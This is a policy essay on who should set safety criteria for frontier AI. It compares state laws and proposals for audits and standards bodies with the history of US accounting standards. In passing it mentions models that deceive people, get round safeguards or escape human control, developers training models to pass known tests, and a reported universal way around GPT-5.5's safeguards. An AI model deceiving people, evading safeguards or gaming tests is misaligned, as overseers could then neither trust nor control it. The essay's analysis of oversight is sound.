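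Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants federal safety standards, thinks such changes are common. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, though it names no cases. A developer may have good reasons to revise a framework, such as finding that an old test no longer measures anything useful.

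The Illinois Act allows such revisions. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Readers can judge the reasons, but no official has to approve the change.

### What the state laws require

| Law | Who chooses the safety criteria? | Does it require an audit? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | No |
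| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| California's SB 813 | Private auditors propose their own methods to a state agency | No |
| California's AB 1405 | It regulates auditors rather than developers | No |

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the New York and Illinois laws use the same basic template.

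The Illinois version of the template defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a large developer as one whose group had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year. The Act sets no comparable numerical threshold for how capable of harm a model may be before its developer must hold it back.

A developer must also describe how it approaches national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but it does not have to adopt any particular one. If a respected standard appeared, every large developer would have to explain publicly how it was approaching that standard.

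### What will the Illinois auditors check?

Illinois was the first state to require an independent audit of AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

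The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act on safety frameworks. That section requires the developer to have a framework on the listed subjects and to follow it, so the auditor checks the developer mainly against a framework the developer wrote.

Suppose one developer's framework bars the release of any model that completes a simulated cyberattack in more than 50 per cent of attempts, and another's sets the limit at 90 per cent. Each company releases a model that succeeds 70 per cent of the time. An auditor would have to report a deviation at the first company but not at the second, although the models are equally capable. The first company could avoid a reported deviation next time by raising its limit to 90 per cent and publishing its reasons.

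The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but does not define the phrase. In financial auditing, a similar phrase refers to the rules for carrying out an audit, not GAAP. Even if AI auditors agreed on how much evidence to collect, they would still need to know what the evidence had to prove.

The audit could still reveal a lot. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, and must assess the developer's internal controls in detail. This should make it harder for a developer to publish a strict framework and then ignore it. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying to protect its secrets, but it must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

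The developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the auditor can still hope that the developer will hire it again next year.

Federal rules may eventually replace some of these requirements. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill let a developer comply by meeting a designated federal standard, if that standard was substantially equivalent and required independent audits.

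### California's private verifiers

California chose to regulate the people who assess AI systems. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a category of "independent verification organisations". The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for choosing these organisations (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

An applicant must show that it is competent and independent, and submit the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider existing standards and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. But the law does not require the agency to write a common test for all verifiers, so two approved verifiers could measure the same model in different ways.

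Developers do not have to hire a verifier. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. A developer that is audited may use the audit as evidence if someone sues over harm from its model, but the audit does not settle the case.

An earlier draft of the bill would have given the state a larger role. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that a new commission would have written both minimum standards for complying with California law and advanced standards based on emerging best practices. The legislature removed the commission before passing the bill.

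The companion law, AB 1405, covers auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they will have to register with the agency from 2029. They must not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and anyone can report their misconduct to the state. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these rules if they meet certain conditions, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them.

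### What has the federal government done?

Congress has not passed a law setting common criteria for frontier models, but the executive branch has intervened in particular releases. According to ARI, federal officials in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and requested a delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI's blueprint for a federal law, describes the criteria behind such decisions as "unspecified". If that is right, outsiders know less about the executive branch's criteria than about anyone else's, even though it has the most power over a release.

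The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump and six technology companies had signed a White House accord on AI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, so a company that falls short of it breaks no law. The auditors will need criteria to check the companies against.

### Proposals for a standard-setting body

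Several people and groups want to take the final choice of criteria away from individual developers, but they disagree about who should make it instead. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes an industry-funded body under federal oversight. ARI wants a federal regulator to set the standards. An early draft of SB 813 would have let California license private bodies to certify models (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the auditors and proposes that a non-profit body supervise them.

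| Proposal | Members | Funding | Authority | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | A board that includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Mostly industry | Writes tests and reviews models, at first voluntarily | Oversees the body; federal agencies and national laboratories help with testing |
| Early SB 813 | Private bodies with renewable three-year designations | The bodies pay fees to cover the state's costs | Certify models and withdraw certificates | The state's Attorney General chooses the bodies and sets minimum requirements |
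| ARI | Federal regulators and examiners | Dedicated government funding | Set binding standards and penalise developers | Keeps the final decision on every standard |
| Brundage and colleagues | A non-profit "auditor of auditors" | AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would fund separate reviews of audit quality | Holds auditors to account, for example by revoking accreditation | Gives final approval to the body's standards |

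### Hassabis's industry-funded body

Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private, industry-funded body that regulates stockbrokers under the SEC's oversight. FINRA succeeded the National Association of Securities Dealers, whose structure the Wheat Committee decided in 1972 not to copy for accounting.

The new body would choose benchmarks and classify any model that scored above certain thresholds as "Frontier-class". Developers would share these models for review up to 30 days before release. Reviewers would test for dangerous skills in areas such as biology and cyber attack, and look for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards.

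Developers would help design the tests at first. Hassabis wants the body to eventually build enough expertise to write its own secret tests, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them without making it safer. The body might update its tests every three months and replace those that have become too easy.

Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. Hassabis argues that most of the money would have to come from industry because the body needs top technical staff and a lot of computing power. He does not say who would decide that the tests were ready or who would appoint the board. These gaps are important because developers would be paying for a body that could keep their products off the market.

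Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis hoped to have the watchdog working before the end of the year.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the agency could block model releases from its first day. Under Hassabis's plan, a developer could decline to take part during the voluntary stage.

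### Licensed private bodies

The early draft of SB 813 would have offered developers a legal advantage for taking part. If someone sued over injury or damage caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. A private body seeking a licence would have had to submit a plan for reducing risks such as cyber attack, biological weapons and models escaping human control.

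Dean Ball, a policy analyst and one of Brundage's co-authors, had proposed a similar system in 2025. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that chose to take part. In return, the developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

This gives a developer a strong reason to join without any law requiring it. It also lets different bodies try different tests, which could be useful while nobody knows which tests work best. But a developer would have a reason to pick the body whose certificate was easiest to get. The government would have to notice when a body's tests were too weak, and would need its own experts to do so.

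### ARI's federal regulator

ARI wants a federal regulator to set minimum standards for every safety framework. The rules would apply to developers that had started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Their frameworks would have to cover:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
- offensive cyber capability;
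- the automation of AI research;
- harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence operations;
- loss of human control.

The blueprint distinguishes compliance assurance, which checks whether a developer follows its framework, from adequacy assurance, which checks whether the framework is good enough. The developer that set its limit at 90 per cent would pass the compliance check after releasing its model, but it could still fail the adequacy check if the federal standard required a limit of 50 per cent.

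Government examiners would do all the checking at first, because ARI thinks no healthy market of private verifiers exists yet. If enough good verifiers emerged, each developer would face two examinations for each type of risk, one by the government and one by a verifier the developer chose. Later, verifiers could do both examinations, with the developer choosing one verifier and the government assigning the other. Only the government could judge adequacy, and it would keep doing some examinations itself.

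ARI also wants the standards to tighten over time. The regulator could relax a technical requirement if safety research made it unnecessary, but could not let the public's margin of safety shrink. This would stop developers from persuading the regulator to weaken its standards a little each year. But the regulator would need a reliable way to measure that margin, and existing tests may not provide one.

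If a model posed a severe and immediate danger not foreseen in the standards, senior officials could order a halt to its development or use. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### A supervisor for the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check a developer against its own safety policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. They also want auditors to be able to choose their own measures of safety instead of accepting the company's. An auditor could then criticise a weak framework, which goes further than the compliance report Illinois requires.

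The paper proposes four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Current practice reaches the lowest level at best, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second level, a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to confidential information and a broader review of how the company manages risk. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. The paper describes the top two levels as technically and organisationally infeasible for now.

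The paper also warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change their models and the software around them. It therefore recommends continuous automated monitoring and further reviews after major releases or serious incidents. An annual audit like the one in Illinois could miss a great deal in a year with several releases.

Brundage and colleagues disagree with ARI about how much to rely on private experts. They doubt that governments alone have the skill, capacity and speed to keep standards high. ARI thinks a well-funded government could maintain the expertise and would fall short only in the number of examinations it could carry out.

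The paper models its supervisory body on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of public companies. A similar body for AI could remove incompetent auditors and make the others' methods more consistent. But the PCAOB does not write accounting rules, and an AI supervisor with only the same powers would not decide how much risk a model may pose.

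## Which lessons of accounting history apply to AI safety criteria?

Several writers on AI policy have proposed accounting as a model. In *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a longer report on AI accountability, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) called accounting's system of standards and audits "an obvious referent" for AI. NTIA thought the system had been relatively effective, and it gathered ideas from public comments for copying parts of the system. Most of these ideas concerned auditors. One was a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to train them and check their qualifications. Another was a yearly audit of companies' internal controls over AI risk.

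NTIA quoted a comment from the audit firm PwC, which called financial reporting a "valuable skeleton" for AI accountability. PwC sells audits, so it had an interest in the comparison. NTIA described the current American system, in which the FASB writes standards and the SEC recognises them, but it did not describe the two earlier committees that the profession had to replace.

The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly has used the comparison more ambitiously. O'Reilly Media's *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* argues that companies would be impossible to regulate if each reported its finances differently. O'Reilly Media's *Preliminary Thoughts on the White House Executive Order on AI* suggests that a government standards body or a non-profit like the FASB should oversee what AI developers disclose. O'Reilly went on to co-direct the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research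 Council. According to the council, the project planned to turn the best practices of companies that were acting responsibly into "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles".

This proved hard. In August 2025 the project republished O'Reilly's essay on accounting with a new foreword (O'Reilly 2025, *One Year Later*). The foreword acknowledges that "we didn't get very far initially" because the project struggled to find a standard language for such a new technology. The project had turned instead to telemetry, the logs and dashboards companies already use to monitor their own systems, and to the protocols that let different AI programs exchange information. It has kept its original aim, which *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues 2025) repeated that October.

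### O'Reilly's version of the history

O'Reilly's account of how accounting standards developed differs from the historical record in ways that matter for AI. He writes that after the 1929 crash the Institute identified the best accounting practices and standardised them, and that the Securities Acts left the details to accountants, who refined the rules for decades until the FASB took over in 1973. He is right that accountants proposed the phrase that GAAP comes from and that private bodies have written most of the rules.

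The Institute standardised little at first. The five principles of 1932 banned a few bad practices, and George O. May's committee opposed requiring all companies to use the same methods. The CAP removed more bad practices but seldom chose between respectable ones. Wheat and colleagues wrote that the CAP left a "superabundance" of acceptable alternatives.

The Securities Acts gave federal regulators the power to prescribe accounting methods rather than leaving them to accountants. In 1938, a divided SEC decided to let the profession take the lead in setting those methods. O'Reilly's statement that the SEC does not define the principles itself is usually true, but the SEC overruled the APB on the investment credit and the FASB on oil wells.

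O'Reilly concludes that AI companies should share their best practices and agree on how to measure them, because regulators working alone may choose rules that sound plausible but fail. But the accountants did most of their early work under the threat that the SEC would write the rules if they did not. The closest precedent for agreement without such a threat is the response to the Stock Exchange's 1933 request. In their replies, companies and their auditors generally accepted the five principles, but four years later Carman Blough was surprised by how often accountants still broke one of them.

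The history suggests five further lessons for people who write AI safety criteria. These lessons are inferences from the historical record, and neither NTIA nor O'Reilly draws them in this form.

### Publishing each company's method does not make results comparable

May's committee thought disclosure and consistency would be enough for investors, but investors still could not compare a shop that used FIFO to value its inventory with one that used LIFO.

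The state AI laws similarly require developers to publish safety frameworks they write themselves. If one developer reports that its model failed all ten attempts at a simulated cyberattack, readers still can't compare that with a rival's result from a hundred attempts.

Developers can even disagree about how much computation was used to train a model, and several laws and proposals use thresholds for that amount to decide which developers to regulate. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) points out that these thresholds need rules on which activities to count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to generate its training data. The model exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶ operations only if both count.

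Disclosure is still worth having. The SEC regulated companies that used conflicting accounting methods for decades, so O'Reilly's claim that regulation would be impossible without common methods is too strong. Good records would also let an outsider redo some of the calculations. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records made at the time.

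There is also a good argument against making developers use the same test now. Nobody knows which tests work best, and if every developer relied on one weak test, they would all miss the same danger. One compromise would follow the APB's rule on earnings per share, which made companies with many convertible securities report a second figure, calculated on a common assumption, beside their main one. Developers could run one common test and publish the result beside those of their own tests. Readers could then compare models on at least one measure, though a developer might train its model to do well on the common test.

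### Recording common practice preserves the alternatives

Under the CAP's test, two conflicting methods could both qualify as principles if both were common. Paul Grady's 1965 inventory had the same weakness.

Three AI developers may be about to repeat this. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The three companies had first wanted federal oversight but now reportedly plan their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). Its main job would reportedly be to set practical benchmarks for the safety commitments they have already made publicly (ETV Bharat, *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*, 2026).

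Because those commitments differ, the authority could write one benchmark for a threshold based on the cost of a cyberattack and another for a threshold based on how much of the attack a model automates. Each company would then meet a recognised standard, but outsiders still couldn't compare them any better. The plans may change before the authority opens, and its founders could merge the thresholds. At least one founder would then have to give up criteria it had publicly defended. CAP members faced a similar choice when a bulletin threatened methods they had approved in signed audit reports.

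Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*. They warn that organisations are already producing inconsistent AI standards that few follow. They want a permanent board for AI auditing, and cite the FASB as one of the bodies that ensure standards are more than "common industry practices". A permanent board may not be enough, though, since the FASB inherited both FIFO and LIFO and never removed either.

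The argument for basing AI safety criteria on developers' current practice is that nobody has a better source. Robert Sprouse and Maurice Moonitz tried to derive accounting principles from basic assumptions, and the APB rejected the result. Developers know which tests have caught real problems. Legislators have also used company practice as a source. The European Union's AI Act copied, almost intact, a system of rules and reviews that companies had built, according to Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*.

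A survey of current tests therefore seems a sensible first step, as long as someone then has the power and a deadline to choose between them, unlike the CAP, which had neither.

### Settle who has authority before the first costly rule

The APB issued Opinion No. 2, on the investment credit, without knowing what the SEC would accept. Within weeks the SEC allowed an alternative, and companies learned that they could defeat the Board by appealing to the SEC.

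An AI standards body would face a similar problem the first time it told a developer to hold back a valuable product. ETV Bharat reports that the new authority would operate independently of government control, so a founding company that disliked a benchmark could presumably ignore it or leave. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed their models while Meta released a similar one, the three companies would have a strong reason to relax the benchmark.

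The Trump administration has considered a different arrangement, in which the SEC would oversee a new AI standards body, according to a July Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2026). Fortune explained that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. But Congress gave the SEC that authority to regulate the securities industry, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law before the SEC could keep an AI model off the market.

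Congress could decide who has authority over AI safety tests without making any test compulsory yet. The best reason to wait comes from Demis Hassabis's proposal. SiliconANGLE quotes him as saying that the tests should become compulsory once they are "effective and robust". A bad compulsory test could block useful models and approve dangerous ones. In the meantime, a law could name the official who will judge whether the tests are ready, set a date for the decision, and establish what happens to a developer that refuses to take part. The APB had no such answers when it issued Opinion No. 2, and it got them only after it had lost.

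### People who write the rules should not depend on those who must follow them

The APB, whose members' firms audited retailers, dropped its rule on instalment sales after retailers complained. The FASB's members had no clients, and they passed several rules that a board of practising auditors would have found very hard to pass.

The planned AI authority would start out less independent than the APB. According to ETV Bharat, its three founders have approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run it, and have contacted Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office, as another candidate. Either might prove independent once in the job, but the companies that must meet the benchmarks would choose who writes them. The Institute, which chose the APB's members, was at least a body of auditors.

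*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations), whose authors include former chief AI advisers of two federal agencies, compares industry-funded evaluators to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. It proposes that AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but that only neutral, non-industry money fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested," so developers would have no say in those definitions.

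There may also be a legal risk. Wheat and colleagues thought a commercial interest in a standard made it harder to defend against an antitrust suit. A small developer that could not afford an expensive test might bring such a suit against three of its largest rivals. The rivals could argue that the test was necessary for safety, but that argument would be more convincing from people who did not work for them.

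People with no ties to the developers may not know enough. The Council on Foreign Relations article calls people who can test advanced models scientifically the scarcest resource, and says that expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. Industry insiders have complained that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation lacks the staff and money to examine the newest models properly. The FASB could recruit from thousands of experienced accountants at many competing firms, whereas a few laboratories employ many of the people who have worked on the most capable models.

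The Wheat Committee's solution was to let experts from companies join the board once they had left their jobs. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for AI auditors who come from developers or go back to them. A similar rule for standard setters would probably also have to make them sell their shares in their former employer. But AI changes so fast that someone who waits two years before joining the board may no longer be an expert on current models.

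Independence does not guarantee good rules either. The law professor Steven Schwarcz argues that Enron and Lehman Brothers both misled investors while technically complying with FASB standards (summarised in Duke Law, 2026). The FASB tightened the rule Enron had exploited only after the company went bankrupt. AI companies could exploit a badly drafted safety test in the same way, even if the people who wrote it were honest.

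### An independent board can still lose in Congress

Congress overrode the APB on the investment credit in 1971. The FASB's members worked full time and had no clients, but the board still backed down on stock options after the Senate voted against its proposal in 1994.

Gadinis thinks accounting "solved this exact problem" and wants an independent board to write AI standards. He argues that since the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision, almost every federal agency answers to the president, so a new AI agency would too. His main example is the International Accounting Standards Board. He says that in 2001 reformers separated it from the industry that funded it, and that in 2009 a board of public authorities gained a veto over its membership but no other power.

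His example is less reassuring than he suggests. The European Commission, one of those authorities, got the international board to change its rules on market values during the financial crisis. Public authorities don't need a formal veto over a standard if they can threaten to stop using it. A president who controlled the SEC could also use it to put pressure on the FASB, and could do the same to an AI board that relied on a federal agency.

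A developer that disliked an AI threshold could warn of economic harm, as technology companies did over stock options. It could say that delaying a model would make the country lose jobs or its lead over China. A technical board would find this claim hard to answer because it might be true.

Some appeals are legitimate, however. How much AI risk the public should bear is partly a political question, and elected officials have a better claim to decide it than a private board. A serious AI accident could kill people who have never used the product, whereas accounting standards mainly affect people who deal with a company.

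In *Rethinking Private Ordering* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Schwarcz proposes giving the government a regular role in accounting by having the SEC approve each FASB standard. He criticizes Congress for responding to Enron by creating a body to oversee auditors rather than standards. The Wheat Committee had rejected a similar proposal because it feared delay and rigid rules. For AI, it might be enough to make political decisions visible. When the FASB retreated on stock options in 1995, it wrote in the standard that it did not think it had chosen the best accounting. An AI board that had to relax a threshold could similarly publish the threshold it preferred and the evidence for it.

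### Does AI have a tradition and a profession?

Wheat and colleagues thought a private standard setter needed a tradition of standard setting and a well-organised profession eager to make it work. They found both in accounting in 1972. They mentioned that private bodies also set standards for car engineering and fire protection.

AI has a growing tradition of safety testing. Gadinis reports that the evaluator METR had access to unreleased models from four developers for a month in spring 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, found a universal way around its safeguards, and published the result. Microsoft's internal review process for sensitive uses of AI has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, and it once led the company to refuse to put live facial recognition on police body cameras.

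AI safety still has no tradition of common standards. Microsoft's reviewers apply Microsoft's rules, and outside testers have not agreed on what counts as a pass. Even Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), which addresses the simpler question of what companies should tell investors about AI, was still a draft for testing in July. In this respect, AI in 2026 looks more like accounting in the early 1930s, when most public companies had an auditor but auditors had not agreed on which methods were acceptable.

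AI auditing is less developed as a profession than accounting was in 1939, when accountants had licences, a national institute and, thanks to the SEC, a guaranteed role in most public companies' filings. Brundage and colleagues describe standards for outside AI assessments as nascent and propose a programme to accredit AI auditors, with several levels and specialties. Evaluators who want confidential information usually have to negotiate individual contracts, and developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

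Miles Brundage, who once worked on policy at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) in January that AI companies were "figuring out the norms of this kind of thing on their own". AVERI, the non-profit he founded, is trying to establish auditing standards. The new state laws should also create paid work for auditors, which could help a profession form. Accounting firms may take some of that work, as O'Reilly expects. They would bring codes of conduct and experience of refusing clients, but would have to hire people who understand the models.

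AI does not yet meet the Wheat Committee's conditions for leaving the work to a private body. The FASB could count on the Institute to discipline auditors who ignored its standards. No organisation could do that to AI evaluators today, so a private AI body would need to get more of its authority from the law than the FASB did. A government agency would avoid part of this problem, but it would still need qualified people to run the tests.

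### Could a standard setter keep up?

The APB took 128 months to issue its Opinion on mergers. An AI standards body that worked at that speed and finished in October 2026 would have started in February 2016, the year before researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Hassabis thinks AI with all of a person's cognitive abilities is probably only "a few short years away". He wants his proposed body to consider updating its tests every three months, which would be 42 times in 128 months.

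Manheim and colleagues explain why fixed standards for AI quickly become outdated. In less than a year, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to read and create images. In early 2023, outside programmers linked several copies of a language model so that it could carry out multi-step plans, which nobody had tested it for. The danger can change even if the model stays the same. A model that writes computer code may pose little biological risk until someone releases better software for designing organisms.

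The APB sometimes set standards quickly. It finished some minor Opinions in about a year, and it issued its Opinion on the investment credit, which became its worst defeat, within about two months of the law that created the credit. Slow research explains only part of its delay over mergers. A body setting AI safety criteria would therefore benefit more from a clear way of reaching decisions that people will accept than from more researchers.

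Regulators could reconcile speed with care by deciding how much risk is acceptable separately from how to test for it. A public body could spend a year debating whether any model should be allowed to give a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon, while technical staff replaced the tests every few months. The body would not have to debate the limit again each time models became too capable for an existing test. But the staff might weaken the limit by choosing easier tests, so someone would have to check their choices.

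### A safety claim can be false

Wheat and colleagues wrote that accounting rests on conventions rather than natural laws. If every shop used FIFO, investors could compare them, and nobody could show that FIFO had given the wrong profit. Some entries, such as an estimate of how many customers will pay, can be factually wrong, but much of a standard setter's work is choosing a convention.

Comparability is worth less in AI than in accounting, because developers could all adopt the same test, pass it and publish identical reports that their models can't help someone attack a hospital's computers, and still be wrong. A common test could also do harm if it made people stop looking for dangers it didn't cover. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, there is no settled science of assessing the most capable models, and reported results leave out much of their uncertainty.

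But this also gives AI standard setters an advantage over accountants, who could argue for decades about a holding gain because no experiment could settle what profit really was. If a model passes a safety test and an independent team then gets it to carry out the attack it was tested for, the test has failed, and its use by many respectable companies is no defense.
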